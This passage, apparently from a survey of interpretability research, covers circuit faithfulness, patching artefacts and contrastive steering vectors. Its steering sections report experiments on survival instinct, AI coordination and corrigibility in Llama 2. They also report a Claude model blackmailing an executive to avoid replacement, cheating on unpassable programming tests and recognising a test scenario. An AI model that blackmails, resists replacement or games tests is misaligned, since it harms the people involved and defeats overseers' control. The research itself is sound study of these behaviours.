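where n is the number of tests and δ the accepted chance of being wrong. With δ at 5%, the margin is 0.14 for 100 tests and 0.04 for 1,000. It is valid only if the researcher fixes n in advance, and Asiaee offers wider bounds for those who check results as they come in. A narrow margin still applies only to the interventions that the researcher chose.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

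A flawed score might be good enough if researchers only want to choose between two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, checked how often faithfulness ranks two circuits of the same size in the wrong order. They ran four search methods on four tasks, including indirect object identification, and compared the resulting circuits.

Their faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They then measured each circuit's accuracy on new prompts, for most tasks by counting how often it gave the same answer as the full model. The table shows the percentage of circuit pairs in which the less accurate circuit had the higher faithfulness score, with the average accuracy lost in those pairs in brackets.

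| Search method | Activations from another prompt | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 44.1% (4.1 points) |
| The same with integrated gradients | 24.4% (1.1 points) | 37.6% (1.4 points) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9 points) | 39.9% (1.4 points) |
| Learned mask over connections | 13.2% (2.0 points) | 42.9% (11.8 points) |

A coin toss would misrank at most half of the pairs. Faithfulness is therefore informative when the replacement activations come from other prompts, and relying on it reduces accuracy only a little on average. With zero ablation, it is not much better than a coin toss.

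Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit receive input from the parts outside it, so replacing the outside activations changes what the inside parts compute. A circuit can therefore score higher than another because the replacements disrupt it less, even if it matches the model's normal computation less closely.

To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's original activations outside both circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and the correction also held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair and needed only one to work, so the result shows that the altered context can cause a misranking, but not that restoring part of the context will usually fix one.

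The accuracy used as the standard here has a similar weakness, because Geng and colleagues also measured it while replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. Accuracy measured this way is a fair check on whether two reasonable scores agree, but it doesn't show which circuit is closer to the mechanism the intact model uses.

### Dormant pathways

Patching can also create an effect that the network doesn't normally have. The risk is greatest when researchers patch a single direction within an activation, as distributed alignment search does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

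h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third unit carries information from the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, using the direction halfway between the first two units, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The hidden units start at (1, 0, 1). The two inputs differ by 4/√2 along that direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction had carried the input. But the patch got this result by using a difference in the first unit, which the output ignores, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

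Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. But distributed alignment search found a direction in that MLP that seemed to carry the position signal between the two groups of heads. Patching that direction from a prompt with the names in the opposite order cut the logit difference by 46.7%.

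Patching the whole MLP layer raised the difference by 8%. A direction inside the layer therefore had a much larger effect than the layer as a whole. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on later layers. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction they found in the residual stream, the reduction fell only from 141% to 128% after a similar removal. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

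*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by Geiger and several co-developers of distributed alignment search, disputed the word "illusion". It applied the removal test to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides accept as the real pathway. The unit failed the test, because removing the part of its direction that the output weights ignore left only 20% of the effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8. Activations in a working network can vary along directions that later weights ignore, so losing most of an effect in this test doesn't prove that a direction is spurious.

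Wu and colleagues also argue that the search in GPT-2's MLP had failed, because patching the direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. Their own studies often reached much higher rates, such as 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several components share the position signal, so a component that shifted the logit difference by almost half would be important even if it seldom changed the answer.

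The reply shows that the removal test is unreliable by itself, but it is a weaker objection to the comparison with the whole layer, which doesn't rely on that test. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer may instead contain two real signals that normally cancel out. But they expect such directions in every MLP layer between two communicating components, and they find it implausible that all those layers contain cancelling signals. Either way, the layer as a whole does little to pass on the name's position in a normal run, and a researcher who saw only the 46.7% would have concluded the opposite.

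### Rival explanations that fit

The algorithm that Nanda, Chan and colleagues found for modular addition has a rival that gives the same answers. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks place the numbers on circles, as the "Clock" algorithm does, but then combine them differently. Instead of adding the two angles, the "Pizza" starts by averaging the two points:

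½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

A clock face shows why this works. On it, 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 both come to 4. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies towards 8, directly opposite, so both are on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on that line, which means the network only has to identify the line to get the sum.

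The two algorithms score a possible answer c differently:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On the clock face, 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency usually isn't at another.

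The strong frequencies in the embeddings, which gave Nanda, Chan and colleagues their first clue, appear in both kinds of network, so someone who knew only the Clock could easily take them as confirmation of it. A researcher who knows both algorithms can distinguish them by checking whether the network's scores shrink as the two numbers move apart. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that combine mechanisms, so the answer isn't always one or the other.

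The Clock and the Pizza make different predictions, but sometimes several explanations fit a single network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues studied networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to search exhaustively. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the tests of causal abstraction on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. In such cases, passing the tests doesn't justify treating an explanation as the only one.

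Large models may have the same problem. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who searched for circuits that overlapped as little as possible and found that structurally different ones could support the same task. Sheng and Fu compared circuits from two models trained to predict steps in simple proofs. The circuits seemed to share most of their attention heads when a fixed rule chose among heads with equal scores. The overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, so a claim that two models share a mechanism can depend on the tie-breaking rule.

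Rival explanations can also come from the map that connects an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. Suppose a network compares two positive numbers by computing their reciprocals, 1/x and 1/y, and checking which is smaller. A researcher claims that it stores x and y and checks which is larger. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) explains that causal scrubbing can't distinguish the two accounts, because any two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x. Researchers can distinguish them by allowing only linear maps between variables and activations, because no straight line passes through more than two points on the curve of 1/x.

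Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which is linear. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, some nonlinear map will align any algorithm with any network. If every input gives a different activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and assign whatever values the algorithm requires. In one experiment, they aligned an algorithm for indirect object identification with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task, and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

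The map can perform the computation that the researcher credits to the network, which is the same problem that powerful probes have. Requiring a linear map greatly reduces this risk, but the test then relies on the linear representation hypothesis. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear search may reject the right algorithm. Researchers can compare the result with a search on an untrained network, as Geiger and colleagues did, but they can't tell from a score alone how much flexibility is reasonable.

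### Stating the assumptions

Economists face a similar difficulty when they infer causes from data, and they normally state the assumptions under which their evidence would identify a cause. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should do the same. None of the ten well-known papers they audited had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of the assumptions. The other four stated none.

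The audit covers only ten papers, chosen by hand and coded by one person, so it doesn't show how common the omission is. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section. It adds little evidence, because its coders read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, and could have missed a section in the main text.

Lin and Liu list the assumptions that each method usually needs.

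| Method | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The circuit includes every causal pathway; patching doesn't activate dormant ones; the measure captures the behaviour of interest |
| Causal abstraction | The match between algorithm and network holds under intervention; the search has found a real match and not a statistical artefact |
| Probing with ablation | The concept is concentrated in the neurons or small subspace under study; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that concept |
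| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary recovers the model's own features; those features don't break down into simpler ones; each has a single meaning; none that matter are missing |

Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if it is, how the evidence supports it. The paper should then number its assumptions and give reasons to believe them. For each core assumption, it should include a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a description of evidence that would count against it. It should also discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate.

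Their worked example is the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues would have had to state that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Their own completeness test counts against the first assumption, because removing certain heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

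## How is a steering vector made from paired examples?

In contrastive steering, the researcher collects pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, subtracts the activations for one side of the pairs from those for the other, and adds the resulting vector to the network's activations in a new run. This doesn't require a hypothesis about a mechanism.

### What subtraction removes

An activation reflects everything the network represents about a text, not just the concept of interest. In the toy network, a text about a happy cat gives [1.2, 0.5, 0.7]. Subtracting the activation for a text that is only about a cat, [0.8, 0, 0.35], leaves [0.4, 0.5, 0.35], which is the happy direction. If the second text were about neither cats nor happiness, its activation would be [0, 0, 0] and the difference would still be [1.2, 0.5, 0.7]. Adding that vector would push the network towards cats as well as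 happiness.

With many pairs, researchers usually average the differences. This gives the same vector as subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one, so the result doesn't depend on which positive is paired with which negative. Pairing still helps because it balances the data. If every positive text about a cat has a negative partner about a cat, the topic contributes equally to both averages and cancels out.

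Marking one text in a pair as positive and the other as negative gives the same information as the 1s and 0s used to train a probe, and someone still has to choose the concept. Pairing adds a control, because the two texts are supposed to differ only in that concept. However, *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which automatically builds contrasts for swapping one word for another, notes that the two texts often also differ in length, syntax and answer format.

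Researchers can also pair examples after collecting them. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) starts with separate positive and negative datasets, then matches each positive activation to the negative one closest to it in direction. The researcher has to label the datasets but doesn't have to write pairs. The drawback is that the network's activations, rather than the researcher, determine which properties the two sides of a pair share.

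### One pair or hundreds

The simplest method, activation addition, needs only one pair. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used pairs as short as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and record the activations h₊ and h₋ at one layer. They then add the difference to the activations of a new prompt at the same layer:

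h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here c sets the steering strength. Steering with the "Love" and "Hate" vector changed the model's completion of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, applied at the best layer, made GPT-2-XL mention them in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without steering.

With a single pair, every other difference between the two prompts stays in the vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs:

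v = (1/n) Σ [h(question, matching answer) − h(question, opposite answer)]

The two examples in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. In one question, the developers say they would like the model to use more slang and ask whether it consents. For a corrigibility (willingness to accept changes) vector, the positive example ends with the letter for "yes" and the negative example with the letter for "no". The researchers record the activation at that letter.

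The effect of the answer letters also has to cancel out. Let b be the difference due to the behaviour and l the difference between reading "A" and reading "B". A question whose matching answer is A gives b + l, and one whose matching answer is B gives b − l. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is b. *Curveball Steering* (2026) therefore shuffles the order of the options in its multiple-choice data.

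Panickssery and colleagues tested vectors for seven behaviours on 50 new questions each. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 20% | 22% | 39% |
| Corrigibility | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| Hallucination | 42% | 54% | 78% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 44% | 49% | 66% |
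| Survival instinct | 28% | 35% | 63% |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 56% | 63% | 60% |
| Refusal | 56% | 78% | 86% |

Adding the vector had the intended effect on every behaviour except sycophancy, which fell slightly. Steering also worked on open-ended questions, where the model wrote its own answers, so the vectors do more than make one answer letter more likely.

### Principal components of the differences

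Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, replaced the average with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. To study happiness, for example, they prompted the model to consider the amount of happiness in a passage and ended the prompt with "The amount of happiness is". They recorded the activation at the prompt's last token for 5 to 128 passages, subtracted the activations in pairs, and took the first principal component of the differences.

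PCA normally begins by subtracting the average, which can remove the concept if every difference points from negative to positive. Suppose two pairs give the differences [1, 0.1] and [1, −0.1], where the first number reflects the concept and the second is noise. Their average is [1, 0], and subtracting it leaves [0, 0.1] and [0, −0.1], so the first component is pure noise. Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference when they compare a prompt that calls for a behaviour with one that doesn't. In the example, this gives [1, 0.1] and [−1, 0.1], with an average of [0, 0.1]. Subtracting that leaves [1, 0] and [−1, 0], so the first component reflects the concept.

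Zou and colleagues call their method unsupervised because they don't need to know which passage in a pair contains more of the concept. But the researcher still names the concept in the template, and PCA doesn't determine which way along the direction the concept increases. In one experiment on truthfulness, Zou and colleagues used 25 labelled examples to choose the direction's sign and the best layer.

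They also tried adding or subtracting the vector depending on which way the activation already leans, h′ = h + sign(h · v)v, which strengthens that lean. Another method computes a new difference for each input by running it under both prompts. This gave much stronger control than a fixed vector, but it needs extra runs each time anyone uses the model.

Researchers also write pairs as free text. The formality pair below comes from *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026).

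| Type of pair | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | "Love" | "Hate" |
| Free text | A request for a professional email about the quarter's results | A request for a casual text message telling a friend the same news |
| Multiple choice | A question about consenting to use more slang, ending with the letter for "yes" | The same question, ending with the letter for "no" |

The free-text pair is closer to how people use language models, but its two texts differ in medium and audience as well as formality. The multiple-choice pair is much better matched, but it represents a behaviour by a single letter.

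### Choosing the opposite, the token, the layer and the strength

The negative example in a pair helps define the concept. Suppose the activation for love is w + s, where w stands for warmth and s for strong emotion, and the activation for hate is −w + s. Love minus hate is 2w, which contains only warmth. Love minus a neutral text with an activation of zero is w + s, so adding this vector would also make the output more emotional. In *Curveball Steering*, a language model writes one answer that strongly shows a trait and a neutral one in formal, unembellished language as the negative, so the vector may partly represent informality.

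The best token to read depends on where the information is. In multiple-choice pairs it is the answer letter, while a trait that runs through a whole response may call for an average over all its tokens. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses a less obvious position, the second-to-last token of each answer. Researchers must also decide where to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues added it at every position after the user's prompt, but *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports better results from steering only the latest token at each step of generation.

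Researchers usually choose the layer by testing different ones. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. In the smaller model, activations for refusing and complying answers formed separate clusters only from layer 10 onwards, which helps explain why earlier layers worked less well. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) also found middle layers most effective in two Llama 3.1 models, and suggests that early layers process low-level features and late layers are too close to the final output. One exception is Turner and colleagues' wedding vector, which worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL and had some effect even at the first layer.

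The last choice is the strength, α in h′ = h + αv. Its values are hard to compare between studies because some researchers scale every vector to length 1 and others keep its original length. Too high a strength makes the text worse. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because both GPT-4 and human readers rated the writing worse at higher values. Turner and colleagues reduced the toxicity of the OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8. On Llama 3, both changes were smaller, with toxicity falling from 0.114 to 0.108 and disfluency rising from 6.3 to 6.7.

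A common way to choose the steering strength is to set a limit on the damage and then look for the strongest effect within it. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* starts with a wide range of strengths, narrows it, and rejects any strength at which more than 10% of answers are neither sycophantic nor the opposite. The researcher therefore needs a way to score the outputs as well as the original pairs.

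### Persona vectors

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, but language models can now write most of them. In Anthropic's 2025 method for persona vectors, the researcher describes a character trait and a language model writes contrasting prompts that encourage or discourage it. Later studies have adapted the method to other traits.

*Persona Matters* (2026) applies it to seven traits relevant to education:

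1. For each trait, write one system prompt that encourages it and one that elicits its opposite.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under both prompts.
3. Ask GPT-4.1-mini to score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and keep only answers that score at least 50 on both.
4. Average the activations over all the tokens in each answer, then subtract the average for the negative answers from the average for the positive ones.

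The study steers at one layer about halfway through each model. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) instead chooses, for each trait, the layer where steering expresses the trait most strongly while coherence stays at 50 or above.

Unlike vectors made from multiple-choice pairs, these come from behaviour the model produced. The answers share a question but can differ in many other ways, so the researcher has less control over how closely they match. The judge also does part of the labelling, so which answers count depends on how the judge interprets the trait.

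### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used much more model-written data. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and began with 171 emotion words such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and circumstances. The researchers checked ten stories for each of 30 emotions by hand.

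They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e is

v_e = m_e − m̄

where m_e is the average over the stories for that emotion and m̄ is the average across all the emotions. There is no opposite to choose, which is convenient for emotions such as "nostalgic" that don't have an obvious one. The stories aren't written as pairs, but every emotion has the same 100 topics, so the topics largely cancel. Whatever all the emotions have in common cancels too.

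Some unrelated properties still affected the vectors. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the principal components that explained half of the variation in its activations, and removed those components from the emotion vectors. They then tested the vectors on prompts that barely differed in wording, such as messages from someone who has taken either a safe or a dangerous dose of Tylenol. Changing only the dose changed how strongly the vectors were active, so the vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary.

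In the first steering experiment, the researchers measured the model's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They converted its choices into scores on the Elo system used in chess, then applied steering vectors to the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 212 points means winning about 77% of comparisons. Across 35 emotions, a vector's steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well its activation had predicted the model's preferences before steering.

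Two other experiments tested for misbehaviour. In one, an AI assistant learned from company emails that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The other experiment measured how often the model cheated on seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The steering strengths in the table are fractions of the typical length of an activation.

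| Steering | Blackmail, strength 0.05 | Cheating on tests, strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" added | 72% | about 70% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | about 5% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | about 10% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | about 65% |

Adding a vector had the opposite effect to subtracting it, and the two emotions had opposite effects from each other. This is good evidence that the vectors control something related to their names, because adding and subtracting should have had similar effects if steering had merely disrupted the model. The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the finished one recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone.

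The "angry" vector raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, and then the rate fell. At high strength, the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat, so a lower blackmail rate didn't mean better behaviour. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant.

Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and 9 of 11 checks succeeded. The vectors again detected emotions that the text only implied and again correlated with preferences, but steering had noticeably different effects on behaviour.

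### Training a vector on its effects

All these vectors come from activations that the researcher records and subtracts. An alternative is to start with an arbitrary vector and adjust it by gradient descent until it has the desired effect on the output, while the model itself stays frozen. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) did this for individual sentences, searching for the vector z that maximises

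Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens, z)

where xₜ is the sentence's token at position t. The researcher supplies only the target sentence, with no opposite, but each sentence needs its own vector.

In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained vectors for general behaviours instead, because of a weakness in multiple-choice pairs. One question was whether to keep some buried gold secretly or report it to the authorities. They inserted the letter for keeping the gold and added a wealth-seeking vector made from such pairs, yet Llama 2 went on to advise against keeping it. The activation at an answer letter may therefore not represent what the model does when it writes freely.

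Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), uses a question with two full responses, r₊ showing the behaviour and r₋ showing its opposite. It minimises the average of

−log sigmoid(dβ [log(P_d(r₊)/P(r₊)) − log(P_d(r₋)/P(r₋))])

where P is a response's probability without steering and P_d is its probability with dv added. The number d is randomly 1 or −1 at each step, so the same vector has to encourage the behaviour when added and discourage it when subtracted. β controls how closely the steered model stays to the original and is often 0.1.

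Suppose adding v makes r₊ four times as likely and r₋ half as likely. The bracket is then log 4 − log ½, or 2.08, and the loss is 0.59, compared with 0.69 for a vector that changes nothing. Training lowers the loss further by widening the gap between the two responses.

Comparing each response's steered probability with its original probability can limit the vector's effect when the desired behaviour is very unusual, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, therefore dropped that comparison. To suppress a concept, their method removes the activation's component along the vector instead of subtracting a fixed amount. With 72 pairs per concept, written largely by a language model, it steered four Gemma models better than BiPO did, though not as well as prompting.

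Training a vector takes more work than subtracting activations. According to *COLD-Steer* (2026), it requires many labelled examples, repeated passes through the data and a search for good training settings. One example may sometimes be enough. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) trained a vector on a single example for a model that handles images and text, and the vector improved results on new inputs. However, the method picks that example from a large dataset, which the researcher still needs.

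A trained vector is also weaker evidence about how the model normally works. Training can select any direction that changes the output as intended, even one the model doesn't use. For example, distributed alignment search, which also uses gradient descent, found a direction with a strong effect in an MLP layer whose overall contribution was small.

### From a vector to text and back

A researcher can look for text that produces the same activations as steering would, instead of editing the activations directly. Akar (2026) tried this in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, with a vector that makes a model answer in German. Akar built the vector from German instructions and responses paired with their English versions, using the activations at the second-to-last token of each response.

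Akar then added the vector at the formatting tokens that separate a user's prompt from the model's response, and recorded the activations at four layers as a target. A search algorithm looked for 20 tokens to put at the end of the prompt that would bring the ordinary activations as close as possible to that target:

L(s) = Σ ‖a(s) − t‖²

Here s is the added text, a(s) is an activation with that text in place, t is the target, and the sum covers the four layers and all the formatting tokens. At each of 250 steps, the algorithm used gradients to propose single-token replacements and kept the one with the lowest loss.

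The original vector made Gemma-2-2B answer in German on 27 of 30 English prompts (90%), and the optimised text did so on 26 (86.7%). Akar also recovered a vector from the text by running the model with and without it, subtracting the activations and averaging the differences over the prompts. Steering with this vector gave German answers 80% of the time.

The recovered vector is a difference in means in which each prompt is its own match. In principle, a researcher could make one from any text that triggers a behaviour, without writing opposites. But Akar's search used the original vector as its target, so these results still depend on the German and English pairs. Text found without a vector might remove that dependence. Akar also searched for text that would make the model begin with a fixed German sentence. This text produced German answers on 83.3% of prompts for Qwen3-1.7B but only 36.7%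 for Gemma-2-2B, and Akar did not make vectors from it.

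## What does a steering vector capture besides the intended concept?

A steering vector contains whatever differs on average between the positive and negative examples. Researchers call the unintended differences confounds.

### How much of a confound survives averaging

Suppose a researcher wants a happiness vector for the toy network and collects happy texts and neutral ones. Cats appear in 80% of the happy texts but only 20% of the neutral ones. If features combine by addition, the average happy activation is the happy direction plus 0.8 of the cat direction, and the average neutral activation is 0.2 of the cat direction. The difference in means is

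v = happy + (0.8 − 0.2) × cat = [0.4, 0.5, 0.35] + 0.6 × [0.8, 0, 0.35] = [0.88, 0.5, 0.56]

Cosine similarity measures how far this has turned the vector. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The happy and cat directions already overlap, with a similarity of 0.69. The new vector has a similarity of 0.95 to happy and 0.89 to cat, so steering with it would push the network towards both.

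Collecting more texts in the same way won't remove the confound. Averaging cancels differences that vary at random from one pair to the next, but the confound is systematic. In practice, the random differences average out quickly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) computed vectors from 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. For most sets, a vector made from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one made from 500. A vector this stable can still contain 0.6 of a confound.

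If one set of contrasting texts mentions cats more often than the other, the steering vector can also capture a cat direction. Balancing the topics removes it, but the researcher has to suspect the imbalance first, and may still overlook differences in text length or the number of exclamation marks. Other confounds are hard to separate from the concept. For example, refusals tend to contain apologies, and a dataset of refusals without apologies would be unusual text.

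### When steering backfires

Balancing can also be insufficient for a confound the researcher anticipated. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made vectors from 40 datasets using Panickssery and colleagues' method, in which each pair contains the same question with opposite answers. They balanced the answer letters and, where the options were "Yes" and "No", those words too.

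They measured the effect by the logit difference, here the score of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the score of the other answer. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line, called the steerability, is positive if adding the vector encourages the behaviour and negative if it discourages it.

Earlier studies had mostly reported averages over many questions, which can hide the questions that steering moved the wrong way. If steering raises the logit difference by 3 on half the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is still +1. Tan and colleagues therefore calculated a slope for each question. Every dataset had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the slopes were negative. In some cases the questions formed two clusters, and the vector steered one of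 them backwards.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Steering worked better on questions about corrigibility when the matching answer was B, and on questions about whether the model knows it is a language model when the matching answer was A. Most datasets with yes-or-no options were easier to steer towards "Yes". These are biases in how far steering moves the answer, so correcting the model's ordinary preference for one letter wouldn't remove them.

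Such a bias is surprising in balanced data. Balancing cancels the letter's own effect, but a bias can remain if the model also represents the behaviour differently for each letter. Suppose the difference is [3, 0] when the matching answer is A and [0, 1] when it is B. With equal numbers of each, the average is [1.5, 0.5]. Its cosine similarity is 0.95 to the first and 0.32 to the second, so the vector mostly represents the behaviour as it appears with A. Tan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the letters left much of the variation unexplained in many datasets.

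The problem doesn't seem to be specific to one model. Tan and colleagues ranked the datasets by steerability on Llama 2 7B and on Qwen 1.5 14B, a model from a different developer, and the two rankings correlated at 0.77. How hard a behaviour is to steer therefore depends largely on the dataset, or on something both models learned about the behaviour.

They also tested the vectors after adding instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer without the instructions were mostly easy to steer with them (correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the effects were weaker on average. Vectors also tended to transfer less well between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved differently, although this relationship was weak. This weaker transfer matters because people usually want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't already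 show.

### What predicts reliable steering

Braun looked for signs of unreliability in the training pairs themselves, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. Each vector came from 250 pairs, and the tests used 500 other questions. Steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

The best-known assumption behind difference in means is that the activation differences of all the contrastive pairs point in roughly the same direction. Braun tested this by measuring the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. In datasets with a higher average similarity, steering had larger effects and shifted fewer answers in the wrong direction.

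The more the pairs' difference vectors vary in direction, the more they cancel when averaged, and the shorter the steering vector is relative to them. In the datasets that were easiest to steer, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector. In the hardest ones, it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities with the steering vector of 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even the best steering vectors therefore average differences that point in considerably different directions.

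A second predictor is how well the vector's direction separates the positive activations from the negative ones. Braun projected both groups onto the line through their averages and calculated

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ is a group's average position on the line and σ² is its variance. If the averages are at 1 and −1 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1. For bell-shaped groups, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. Datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer, and more reliably so.

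Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations are consistent with that explanation, but also with the simpler one that the dataset mixes several behaviours, each with its own direction. Braun acknowledges that the study can't establish the cause.

Trained linear classifiers separated the two groups almost completely, even in datasets where the groups overlapped along the steering direction. This gives little support to Braun's account, because Braun measured this separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers, enough for a classifier to fit even random labels.

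Better prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun made vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some of which included explicit instructions or five worked examples of the behaviour. All seven kinds worked on average, but none was clearly best, and each moved between 29% and 43% of answers in the wrong direction. The vectors often differed from one another, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

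The same datasets were mostly easy to steer with all seven kinds of vector. Results on individual questions varied much more between vectors, and some pairs of vectors tended to succeed on different questions. This would make sense if each vector contained part of the behaviour along with other properties specific to its prompts. But the tests all used the same question format as the simplest of the seven prompts, which may have favoured the vector made from that prompt.

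Multiple-choice questions may add another confound, because many of them ask a model to describe itself. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of making steering vectors on four open models. It applied the same vectors at the same strength while the models filled in questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed what the models said about their risk-taking were largely separate from those that changed what they did. A vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may therefore do little to make it act cautiously.

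### Similar vectors, different effects

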